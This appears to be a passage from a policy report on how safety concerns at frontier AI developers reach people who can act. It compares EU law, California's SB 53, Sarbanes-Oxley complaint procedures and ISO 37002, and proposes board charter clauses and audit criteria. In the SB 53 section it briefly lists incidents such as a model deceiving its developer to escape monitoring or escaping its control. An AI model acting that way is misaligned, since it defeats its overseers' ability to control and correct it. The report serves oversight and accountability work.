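The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which simplified parts of the AI Act, left Article 87 and the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. However, it postponed the main duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, a company that does not meet those duties is not in breach of them, so a staff member who reports it may not be reporting a breach. The EU Whistleblower Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur, so a report made shortly before the new dates might qualify.

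Staff can also report directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most general AI models. In November 2025, it opened a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to the companies it oversees. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. Members of the public must identify themselves to complain through the route described in the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

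The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within fourteen whether it is responsible for the case, and report back within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Fourteen working days is nearly three weeks, so the engineer could not count on the AI Office to intervene before a launch either.

AIWI called the tool excellent news and noted that three dedicated staff members receive all reports. AIWI had advised on drafting the tool's policies, so it is not a neutral judge, but it conceded that the office's ability to enforce was unproven. People outside the EU can use the tool but get no EU protection against retaliation, so a researcher in San Francisco would be relying on the office's confidentiality.

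### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers a narrower group of people but, in one respect, lets them report more. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

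The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, of which only OpenAI was a large frontier developer. That count depends on what companies disclose about their computing, and it will have gone out of date quickly. An auditor inside a company can ask for its training records to determine whether it falls into either category.

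The law gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The Institute notes that the definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, although developers often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

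A covered employee may report what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves no violation of law. She can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation, including one of SB 53, to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority over them or over the problem.

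A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

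California requires large frontier developers to run a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists further duties. The company must send the reporter monthly updates on the investigation and what it has done in response, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary of reports and responses. Officers and directors accused in a report do not receive that summary. Each year, the company must also give staff a written notice of their rights that employees acknowledge.

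| | EU Directive | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a channel | Employers with 50 or more workers | Large frontier developers |
| Who can use it | The company's workers, and others if it allows | Covered employees; probably all employees for violations |
| Anonymous reports | Each country decides | The company must accept them |
| Acknowledgement | Within 7 days | No separate rule |
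| News for the reporter | Within 3 months of acknowledgement, with grounds | Monthly |
| Who else must hear | Nobody in particular | Officers and directors, quarterly |
| Who proves what about retaliation | Employer must justify the treatment | Burden also shifts to the employer |

The EU rules focus on telling the reporter the grounds for the decision, while SB 53 also requires the company to inform its directors. A developer could comply with the Directive without its board hearing of a safety report. SB 53 already requires any large frontier developer to do something close to Anthropic's quarterly board update, which looked like the best feature of either published policy.

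In its published procedure for safety concerns, OpenAI does not commit to monthly updates for the reporter or quarterly summaries for the board. The company may provide both under an internal procedure, so an auditor should ask to see it before concluding that anything is wrong. The auditor can easily check whether the company meets the deadlines in it, since a report open for five months should have produced at least four monthly updates.

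### What happens if the company retaliates

Covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue, seek an injunction, and recover their legal fees if they win. The state can impose only a small penalty, which the Institute puts at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as large, takes in $10,000 in about ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, but the employee who brings it may have just lost her job.

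The Institute also found that SB 53 lets an employee use the anonymous process if she acts in good faith, but lets her claim for retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. An employee who reports an honest suspicion that turns out to have little basis, and who is then identified, may therefore have no claim under SB 53, even though she used the channel as the law intended. The Directive similarly requires reasonable grounds. An auditor should check whether the company's own policy protects every good-faith report, since such a policy would close the gap with little burden on the company.

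Outsiders cannot easily tell how often staff have used SB 53, because the law exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records rules. A lack of news about reports would therefore not show that nobody is reporting. Enforcement should be easier to trace, because retaliation lawsuits and civil penalty cases normally leave public court files. Inside a company, an auditor can compare the quarterly summaries with the reporting channel's log.

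State officials who receive a report may also be unable to do much about it. The Institute points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Agencies can be slow to respond, as David Lochridge found when he complained about the Titan submersible.

### Three reports under both laws

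Suppose a security engineer finds that anyone on the staff can copy the files of her company's most capable model. The AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives inadequate cybersecurity for such a model as its example of a breach that an employee can now safely report. If EU law governs her working relationship, she has a channel, deadlines and the presumption in court. She can also go straight to the AI Office. A colleague in California would have to show that the same facts break a state or federal rule or create a catastrophic risk.

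The mismatched checkpoint is harder to classify. The AI Act also requires developers of these models to evaluate them, so wrong scores might amount to a breach if the company relied on them to meet that duty. If the evaluation was purely voluntary, the engineer has evidence that the company broke its own safety framework, which is not in itself a breach of EU law. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule without formally breaking it, but such a rule must still exist.

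California law is much clearer. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a commitment in the framework violates state law. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Any employee is protected when reporting either kind of violation. This matters to the engineer because she found the log while doing other work and may not count as a covered employee.

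The law lets a company weaken the commitments in its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Employees can then report breaches only of the terms that remain. An auditor therefore has reason to read each version of the framework alongside the reports staff made while it was in force.

A company could test the right model, follow its framework, and still decide to launch when a biologist on its safety team believes the tests show that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The Directive would protect her only if her report concerned a breach. "Imminent or manifest danger" does not replace that requirement, because the phrase describes how serious a breach must be before she can go public. The AI Office invites information about activities that could endanger health even if no rule is in question, so she could report there, but she could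 not be sure of protection. Her lawyer might argue that the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks makes a dangerous launch unlawful. If she reasonably believed that, she might qualify for protection even if a court later disagreed.

She has a better case in California. She works on the relevant risk, SB 53 lists help with a biological weapon, and more than 50 people could easily be harmed. Her colleague who fears that criminals will use the model to hack into hospitals has a weaker case, because SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. This excludes a model that helps human hackers, however much damage they do.

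### How wide should protection be?

The Directive and California's SB 53 both limit whistleblower protection, and there are reasons for these limits. The Directive's recitals describe the reasonable-grounds requirement as a safeguard against malicious and frivolous reports, and they balance protection for public disclosures against an employer's interest in managing its business. A definite rule also makes it clear to managers which reports carry legal consequences. The Institute for Law & AI wants wider protection but accepts one argument for limiting SB 53 to covered employees. Under that argument, people who work on critical safety incidents are best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed.

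Bommasani and colleagues, on the other hand, suggested that lawmakers consider broader protection, and the Institute's ideal law would protect reports of all reasonable risks. The Institute objects that staff cannot calculate whether a new kind of harm would reach 50 people, and fears that those who are unsure will keep quiet. Read literally, SB 53 does not treat a danger to 49 people as catastrophic, but New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person.

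The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would move towards the wider view. According to *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a review by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or security failures that could let others acquire the technology. The bill as introduced covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, and the review mentions no minimum number of deaths. In November 2025 AIWI still called the Act "envisioned", so an auditor should confirm its status before relying on it.

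Much of the disagreement is about where a report may go. If the biologist tells her company's safety officer that a lawful launch is dangerous, no secret leaves the company, and the worst result of a mistaken report is some wasted time. If she sends the test results to an agency or a newspaper, she may spread the information that makes the model dangerous. That is a good reason to define narrowly what staff may take outside the company, but not to limit what they may raise inside it. Neither the Directive nor SB 53 distinguishes between internal and external reports in what it covers. The Directive requires a breach whether the reporter tells her employer or an authority, and SB 53 sets the same threshold for telling a manager as for telling the Attorney General.

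A company's own policy can cover safety concerns that involve no broken rule. OpenAI's already does, and it forbids retaliation for raising them. But such a policy does not change the burden of proof in court. An employee who relies on it after a bad performance review may have to prove that her report caused the bad review.

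## Sarbanes-Oxley complaint procedures and the board

Under California's SB 53, the directors of a large AI developer get a quarterly summary, written by someone else, of safety reports. US accounting law goes further. A listed company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts and outside auditor, must itself set up the procedure for accounting complaints. This is the closest precedent for a duty to let staff reach the board about safety. Congress created this requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after two accounting frauds in which insiders' warnings took very different routes.

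### Enron and WorldCom

Sherron Watkins was a vice-president at Enron, an energy trader that hid debts and losses in partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. In August 2001 the chief executive resigned. Kenneth Lay, the chairman, took over and invited staff to send in questions. Watkins sent an unsigned letter warning that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals", then gave her name and met Lay a week later.

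Lay gave the matter to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on some of the deals she was complaining about. Enron and the firm agreed that the lawyers would not second-guess the accounting, which the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. The lawyers saw no need for a wider investigation. One of them advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers from dismissal. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

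In the spring of 2002, Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team at the telecoms company WorldCom found that the company had booked billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She instead went to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, and within about two weeks WorldCom had fired Sullivan and announced a $3.8 billion misstatement.

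The comparison makes the audit committee look a little better than it should. Cooper's job already gave her access to Bobbitt, and she brought ledger entries that another accountant could check. Watkins had neither advantage, and Enron's directors might not have helped her, because they had waived the company's conflict-of-interest rules so that Fastow could run the partnerships.

### Section 301 and Rule 10A-3

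Section 301 of the Act requires each audit committee to set up procedures for receiving, retaining and handling complaints from anyone about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing. The committee must also set up procedures for employees to submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, implemented these requirements in 2003 through Rule 10A-3, which bars stock exchanges from listing companies that don't comply.

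The same rule requires the audit committee, which receives the complaints, to be independent. Its members may not take consulting fees from the company or be affiliated with it in other ways. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company has to pay for them. With that power, Enron's audit committee could have given Watkins's letter to a firm that had not worked on the deals.

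The SEC let each audit committee choose procedures that suited its company's circumstances, reasoning that a small company and a multinational would need different ones. This spared small companies the cost of a system built for large ones, but it left the rule without a deadline, a duty to reply to the employee, or a definition of "treatment". The rule also does not require companies to publish their procedures.

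Section 806 protects employees of listed companies from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe to be fraud on shareholders, a breach of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. The protection covers reports to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or anyone in the company with authority to investigate. The Supreme Court extended it to employees of a listed company's contractors in 2014, and in 2024 it held that an employee need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. An employee who has suffered retaliation must first complain to the Labor Department.

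### What happens to a complaint

At a typical large company, an outside firm runs the hotline and passes reports to the legal, compliance or internal audit department. Staff there separate accounting complaints from the far more common ones about personnel matters. Serious accounting complaints, and any that name a senior executive, should go straight to the audit committee's chair, who decides whether internal audit can investigate or the committee needs outside lawyers. The committee usually receives a list of the rest, with the status of each case, at its regular meetings.

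The procedure's weak point is how complaints are sorted. The audit committee is responsible for the procedure, but employees who report to the chief executive often decide what counts as an accounting complaint.

The external auditor gives no separate opinion on whether the hotline works, but under PCAOB standards it must ask the audit committee whether it knows of tips or complaints about the company's financial reporting, including any from its whistleblower programme, and how it responded. Poor oversight by the committee is a sign of a material weakness, a serious flaw in the company's controls over its accounts. If the auditor learns of a likely illegal act, it must make sure the committee knows, and if the company fails to deal with a serious one, the matter can reach the SEC.

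Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, shows how an allegation can fail to reach the audit committee even at a company that has been subject to Section 301 for about five years. In May 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior finance employee, wrote to Lehman's management about accounting problems, and the audit committee asked for an investigation. In June Lee told the auditor, Ernst & Young, that the bank was moving about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter. Anton Valukas, who examined the collapse for the bankruptcy court, found that Ernst & Young met the audit committee the next day and did not mention this allegation. Ernst & Young stood by its work.

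### Whether it worked

The best evidence in favour comes from companies' own hotline records. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million reports from roughly a thousand listed US companies, supplied by the hotline provider NAVEX. An increase of one standard deviation in staff use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the following three years. But most of the reports had nothing to do with accounting, and the study can't separate the effect of the hotline from that of good management, which probably both encourages reporting and prevents lawsuits.

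*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors or the SEC did, but their share did not rise after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In about four out of five cases with a named employee, that person alleged dismissal, forced resignation or a serious change of duties. The data end two years after the Act and exclude any fraud that an audit committee stopped before it became public, so they would miss the main effect of a working complaint procedure.

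Sarbanes-Oxley requires audit committees to accept anonymous reports, but directors may not take them seriously. In an experiment with experienced audit committee members, Hunton and Rose (2011) found that directors considered anonymous allegations less credible than signed ones and devoted fewer resources to investigating them. They were also less willing to investigate allegations that threatened their own reputations. The cases were hypothetical, and directors may do better on real ones with lawyers present.

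Employees rarely won early cases under Section 806. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years and found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% on appeal to administrative judges. Some of the claims were surely weak, and some employees missed the filing deadline, which was then 90 days and is now 180. Even so, employees who knew these success rates had good reason not to report concerns.

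Critics say many of these procedures are only a formality. That is hard to disprove, because a company complies with the rule once its committee has adopted a procedure, whether or not anyone trusts it. None of these studies measured how often an accounting complaint reached the committee in the employee's own words, which is what an auditor of escalation paths most needs to know.

### Which AI developers are covered

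Rule 10A-3 has long applied to Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and to Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) called its public offering the largest on record. OpenAI was still private then, so the rule did not apply to it.

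According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the board. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report.

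The exemption does not extend to the audit committee. The committee must have procedures for handling accounting complaints, and its members must be independent, though a newly listed company has up to a year to replace any who aren't. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes this committee as helping to oversee the safety and security of models. No exchange rule requires such a committee to take complaints or exclude executives. Anthropic's firmest public promises to staff with safety concerns therefore remain those in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

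An Anthropic accountant who doubts a revenue figure has a legal right to report the concern anonymously to independent directors, while a colleague who doubts a bioweapons evaluation has to rely on company policy and SB 53.

Listing does help some safety staff indirectly, because it turns statements about safety into statements to investors. Sharma reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, analyses each model before release for capabilities that could help cyberattackers. Suppose the engineer who suspects that her company tested the wrong checkpoint works at Anthropic, and the test measured hacking ability. If managers knew the scores came from an earlier version and launched anyway, the prospectus could mislead shareholders, and Section 806 might protect her report. An honest mix-up would not be fraud.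 Her report also would not count as an accounting complaint, so the audit committee would not have to accept it under its complaint procedures.

Listing also gives employees a financial reason to keep quiet. Most existing shareholders cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the offering, until mid-May 2027, although non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of theirs from the first day. Until then, an employee whose report delays a launch may lower the value of shares that she and her colleagues can't yet sell.

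### What carries over to safety

The independent recipient for complaints is the provision that would work best at AI developers. Bobbitt could act because Sullivan had no power over his job, and no executive should have power over the job of a director who hears that a launch is unsafe. The right to hire advisers matters even more for safety than for accounting. Neither member of Anthropic's safety committee comes from AI research, so without their own adviser they would have to ask the company's evaluation team whether its test was valid.

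Accounting complaints are easier to settle than safety concerns about AI models. Accountants work from a common set of rules, an outside firm audits the accounts every year, and a company that gets them wrong may have to restate them. Safety evaluation has no comparable rules or required annual audit, and a company that launches a risky model without incident may never learn whether the employee who objected was right.

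Accounting complaints and safety complaints differ less than they seem to. Accounting is full of contested estimates, such as how many loans will go bad, and Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had approved the company's partnerships. Some safety questions have definite answers, such as whether the tested checkpoint was the one released. A board committee can rule on that kind of complaint as an audit committee would. When experts disagree about whether a model is safe enough, the committee can only make sure that somebody with authority has considered the objection and given reasons.

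A safety committee may lack the leverage of an audit committee, which appoints the outside auditor whose signature a listed company needs to file proper accounts. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, and quotes a law professor who had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. Sharma explains that under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to risks that other developers already create. In that case, directors need to hear any staff objection before they vote, because afterwards they would be judging a complaint about their own decision, which Hunton and Rose's experiment suggests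 they would do badly.

OpenAI is stronger on this point, although Rule 10A-3 does not apply to it. Its agreement with California's attorney general lets the Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker.

Directors also need to be able to afford the delay. Sharma suggests that finance chiefs work out the cost of a 90-day pause before approving a launch. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year, so delaying one model probably wouldn't leave it short of cash. Pressure against a delay is more likely to come from investors, who have just seen revenue grow 47% in a quarter.

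### A charter clause for safety complaints

A board could give its safety committee the same duty by adding a clause to the committee's charter, the document that sets out its powers. Paragraphs 1, 2 and 5 below adapt Section 301, and the others fill gaps the SEC left.

1. The Safety Committee shall establish procedures for the receipt, retention and treatment of complaints about model evaluations, safeguards, security and compliance with the company's safety framework.
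2. Employees and contractors may submit to the Committee, confidentially or anonymously, any good-faith concern that a model, practice or decision could cause serious harm, whether or not it breaks a rule.
3. The reporting channel shall send the full text of each report to the Committee's chair and to the company's safety officer at the same time. Nobody whose work or decision a report questions may screen, summarise or investigate it.
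4. If a report concerns a release due within 30 days, the chair or a named deputy shall decide within 48 hours, in writing and with reasons, whether to hold the release. The company shall not release the model before that decision.
5. The Committee may hire its own technical advisers at the company's expense.
6. The Committee shall send its decision and reasons to the person who reported, through the anonymous channel if necessary.
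7. Reports about a member of the Committee shall go to the lead independent director.

Paragraph 4 is the one managers would resist. It lets any employee force a decision within two days but not a delay, so it gives nobody a veto. Someone could still file one report after another to slow a launch, but the chair can answer a repeated complaint by pointing to the earlier decision if the new report contains no new facts.

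A simpler option would be to make the audit committee responsible for safety concerns too, since it already has a hotline, a complaint log and members whose independence the stock exchange enforces. But those members' expertise is mainly in accounting, and they schedule their meetings around financial reporting.

Each duty in the clause should leave a record, and most of the records can be checked against another that different people keep.

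| Duty | Record that would prove it | Evidence against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Committee sets the procedures | Dated procedures and the minutes adopting them | Management adopted them and the Committee never discussed them |
| Full text reaches the chair | The hotline provider's log, obtained from the provider, and the Committee's own log | A report that appears only in the provider's log |
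| No conflicted handler | Names of everyone who handled the report, and the sign-offs on the disputed work | The same name on both |
| Decision before release | The chair's written decision and the release approval, both with times | A decision dated after the release, or one without reasons |
| Independent advice | The adviser's contract and notes | Technical disputes settled on the evaluation team's word alone |
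| Reply with reasons | The message sent through the channel | "Matter closed" |

If the engineer sends her report at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, six days before a Monday launch, the chair has until 9 a.m. on Thursday. An adviser can compare the digital fingerprints (short codes calculated from a file's contents) of the two model files, which should take a few hours. If the fingerprints match, somebody reused an old label, and the chair can clear the launch and tell the engineer why. If they differ, the engineer's suspicion was correct, but the chair still has to decide whether the last round of training changed the model enough to matter. With four days left, the chair can order a new test, hold the release, or write down why the old scores are good enough.

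To check that the company followed the clause, the auditor needs to know when the engineer sent the report, when the chair received it, when the chair decided, and when the company released the model. These events should have happened in that order, with the chair deciding no more than 48 hours after the engineer sent the report.

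## ISO 37002 as a set of audit criteria

An auditor can measure an escalation path against ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), which is a fuller guide to running a reporting system than the relevant laws. The EU Directive and SB 53 set deadlines and a few duties, and Sarbanes-Oxley leaves the procedure to each audit committee. The standard was published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. In GAN Integrity's interview *ISO 37002 new whistleblowing management system standard*, one of the drafters explained that the group compared Australian, Japanese, British, Canadian and French guidelines, found gaps in all of them, and built on the most useful parts. Because of this, a company would find it hard to dismiss the standard as one auditor's preference.

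ISO confirmed the standard on 30 July 2026, according to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, so the 2021 text remains current. No revision appears to be under way.

### What the standard covers

The standard rests on three principles. Staff should be able to trust the system, the people who handle reports should be impartial, and the company should protect reporters, witnesses and those whom a report accuses. It has four operating steps: receiving reports, assessing them (which includes triage), addressing them, and concluding cases. These steps match the later stages of the engineer's path, from intake to the reply. The standard supports the earlier stages, noticing a problem and deciding to speak, mainly through training and communication.

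ISO's definitions suit safety concerns better than most legal ones. ISO 37002 defines wrongdoing as any action or omission that can cause harm, now or in the future, including a breach of the organisation's own policies or a risk to public health and safety. The concern of the biologist who objects to a lawful launch fits this definition, but the Directive would protect her only if she were reporting a breach of EU law. Companies that find "whistleblowing" too accusatory may call it "raising a concern" instead.

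ISO's definition of a report also covers spoken ones, so an engineer who tells a launch review that the scores may belong to another checkpoint has already made a report, even if nobody writes it down.

The standard is also stricter about harm to reporters than most policies are. Its term "detrimental conduct" covers both retaliation and failure to take reasonable care to prevent harm. An investigator who carelessly reveals the engineer's name has therefore engaged in detrimental conduct, even if he meant well.

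ISO 37002 is narrower in requiring that another person in the reporter's position would share her belief. The engineer meets this test, since anyone who saw the mismatched identifier would wonder about it. A colleague with only a hunch might not, so an auditor should check that the developer examines the evidence before rejecting a report as unreasonable.

### Turning "should" into a criterion

The working clauses of ISO 37002 use the verb "should", as the training and certification body PECB notes in *ISO 37002:2021 Whistleblowing management systems*. A certificate normally confirms that a company meets requirements worded with "shall", and ISO 37002 has none. WhistleB, a provider of reporting systems, contrasts it with the bribery and compliance standards, which do lead to certificates, and says companies can integrate it into them. If a developer offers a certificate as proof that its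 reporting channel works, the auditor should check which standard and activities the certificate covers.

Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems. According to Aviso Consultancy's *Reporting of concerns*, one of its controls requires an organisation to have a process for reporting concerns about its role with respect to an AI system. But *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, calls the standard light on detail, so a certified company could have little more than a web form.

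Summaries of ISO 37002 often make it sound more binding than it is. Speeki, which sells reporting software and assessments against the standard, describes what ISO 37002 "actually requires" and then concedes that it contains no requirements. An auditor should buy the standard and work from its text.

ISO defines an audit as a process for finding out how far an organisation meets the audit criteria. ISO 37002 doesn't supply those criteria, so somebody has to write them. Speeki reports that under the standard each operating step should happen "without undue delay". Speeki's own target for acknowledging a report is three working days, while EU law allows seven days. A company that took six days could pass or fail depending on which limit was chosen. If the auditor and the company agree on the limit before anyone opens the files, neither can choose one to suit the result.

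Scores from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) show how far judgements can move when a criterion is loose. In July 2025 the Institute gave Anthropic 7 out of 10 for measuring how well its reporting system works and 8 for outside certification of it. That November it gave Anthropic 0 for both. Anthropic may have stopped doing these things or given the Institute different information, or the scorers may have become stricter. A criterion that named the measurements and documents required would have narrowed the possible explanations.

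A usable criterion states who does what, by when, and what record it leaves, so that two auditors with the same file reach the same verdict. The board's safety committee should approve the criteria, because executives who approved them would be setting the test for how complaints about their own decisions are handled. A company may have good reasons to depart from a recommendation. For instance, a developer with 40 staff may not be able to spare a full-time triage officer. The company should write down its reasons in advance so the auditor can judge them.

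### Eight criteria for an AI developer

The recommendations in the table follow ISO's definitions and Speeki's account of the clauses. The criteria are one way to make them testable.

| ISO recommendation | Criterion | Evidence to ask for | Adaptation for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board reviews the system at planned intervals (5.1.1) | Directors see every safety concern each quarter, including those that managers dismissed | Board papers and minutes, compared with the case log | Each entry names the model and its release date |
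| At least one channel runs outside the management hierarchy (8.2) | Staff can write to a director or outside provider, and no executive can open or delete the message first | Access rights, exported from the system | Contractors and visiting evaluators can use it too |
| Spoken reports count (3.10) | A manager who hears a concern she can't settle logs it the same day | Launch-review notes, compared with the case log | The launch-review form has a space for unresolved objections |
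| Channels are secure (8.2) | Staff can submit restricted material, and a cleared handler opens it within a day | List of cleared handlers; access records | Outside hotlines take a file reference, and the file stays on the developer's systems |
| Handlers triage against set criteria and record their decisions (8.3) | A qualified person with no part in the work rates each concern about a model within 24 hours, with reasons | Triage notes, staff rota, project records | The triage officer has experience of model evaluations |
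| Triage includes preliminary measures (3.12) | If a release will come before the inquiry can finish, someone with power to hold it decides first, in writing | Times of the report, the decision and the release | The release system blocks approval until the decision is on file |
| Protection starts on receipt (8.4.2) | Before contacting the team concerned, the handler notes who could guess the author, and asks for her consent | Dated notes and messages | The handler checks how many people could have seen the log or model |
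| Cases end with documented findings and feedback (8.5) | The reporter gets the decision and reasons, and a week to reply before the case closes | The closing message and any reply | If the reasons are secret, a cleared colleague of her choice reads them for her |

Secrets need particular care, because the engineer's best evidence may be a test log that reveals how the company trains its models. Attaching the log to a form run by an outside firm may break security rules, but without it she can report only "I think there is a problem with the scores". Giving a reference to the file solves this as long as the handler has clearance to open it, which Columbia's managers lacked for the military images.

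### The triage criterion in full

In Speeki's account of clause 8.3, whoever assesses a report should ask whether it is in scope, how severe and urgent the problem may be, and what risk the reporter faces, and should document the answers. A board might agree this criterion with its auditor:

> Within 24 hours of a report about a model, a triage officer records how serious and urgent it is, her reasons, the next decision it affects and the date of that decision. She has run or reviewed model evaluations in the past two years and had no part in the work the report concerns.

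Three details need settling beforehand. The clock should start when the employee sends the report, because otherwise an unopened report would never be overdue. It should run through weekends, because a report sent on Friday evening may concern a Monday launch. A deputy who meets the same conditions must cover for the officer during absences.

The auditor learns from the hotline provider when each report was sent, and from the company's case system when it was triaged. Project records show whether the officer has worked on evaluations, including the one in question, and the launch calendar shows which decision came next. Because there are only a handful of reports about models each year, the auditor can read them all.

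Suppose the engineer reports at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, six days before launch, and by 4 p.m. a compliance officer has marked her report "version labelling, low priority". The company has met the deadline but still fails, because the officer has never worked on an evaluation, gave no reasons, and did not record that the launch is on Monday. A note that passes could also be short: "Scores may be from an earlier checkpoint. Monday's launch approval relies on them. Someone outside the evaluation team will compare the files by noon tomorrow."

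The auditor and the board should also agree on which shortcomings are serious enough to fail the procedure. If the company has not named both a qualified officer and a deputy, the procedure fails on design, and the auditor doesn't need to read any reports to conclude this. If a release goes ahead before anyone has triaged a concern about it, the procedure fails in operation, however well staff handled the rest. A triage that took 30 hours when no decision was near is a lapse to record, and several of these in a year would count as a failure.

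An officer who mistakenly rates a concern as minor does not fail the criterion if her reasons made sense given what she knew at the time. Otherwise the auditor would be judging with hindsight, and officers would protect themselves by marking everything urgent.

A clean result from a few reports is weak evidence. If staff mishandle one report in ten, an auditor who checks 12 reports will still find no problems 28% of the time (0.9^12). If no reports arrived, the auditor should record the criterion as untested, not as met, and can then test it with a simulated report.

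ISO recommends regular internal audits of the system, which raises the question of who should do them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes that internal auditors also serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers, take cases to the board, and advise staff on how to protect themselves. That would give the engineer a route past the evaluation team. But internal auditors who receive reports can't also audit their own handling of them, so someone else would have to audit that channel. Speeki argues for outside assessors more generally, because internal auditors work for the organisation they examine. Speeki sells such assessments, but its argument is fair where internal audit runs the channel itself.

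### Whether the standard improves results

None of these accounts of ISO 37002 shows that organisations that follow it handle reports better. ISO lists expected benefits, such as catching wrongdoing early. It also notes that organisations learn of much wrongdoing from insiders, which is a reason to have a reporting system but not evidence that the one in the standard works better than others. Speeki describes seven common gaps from its assessments but doesn't report how often they occur or whether closing them helped. The study of NAVEX hotline records, which linked heavier hotline use to fewer lawsuits, was published before the standard, so it didn't test the standard's effects.

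Good evidence would be hard to collect. Because nobody issues certificates, there is no register of organisations that follow the standard to compare with those that don't. Companies also adapt it freely, so two that claim to follow it may have little in common.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute treated ISO 37002 as a "gold standard" and gave it 8.35 out of 10, against 3.56 for OpenAI, the best of the seven developers in that edition. The scores compare only texts, but they can still help an auditor find weak points in the standard, which got only 4 for letting reporters appeal and 3 for protecting those who go public. The Institute didn't score the standard on AI safety, so adaptations for that have to come from elsewhere. One source is the Institute's own items, such as protection for staff who report that the company deceived outside evaluators or suppressed test results.

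An auditor can use ISO 37002 to decide what to examine, but should not present conformity with it as proof that safety concerns reach people who can act on them.

### Paperwork and outcomes

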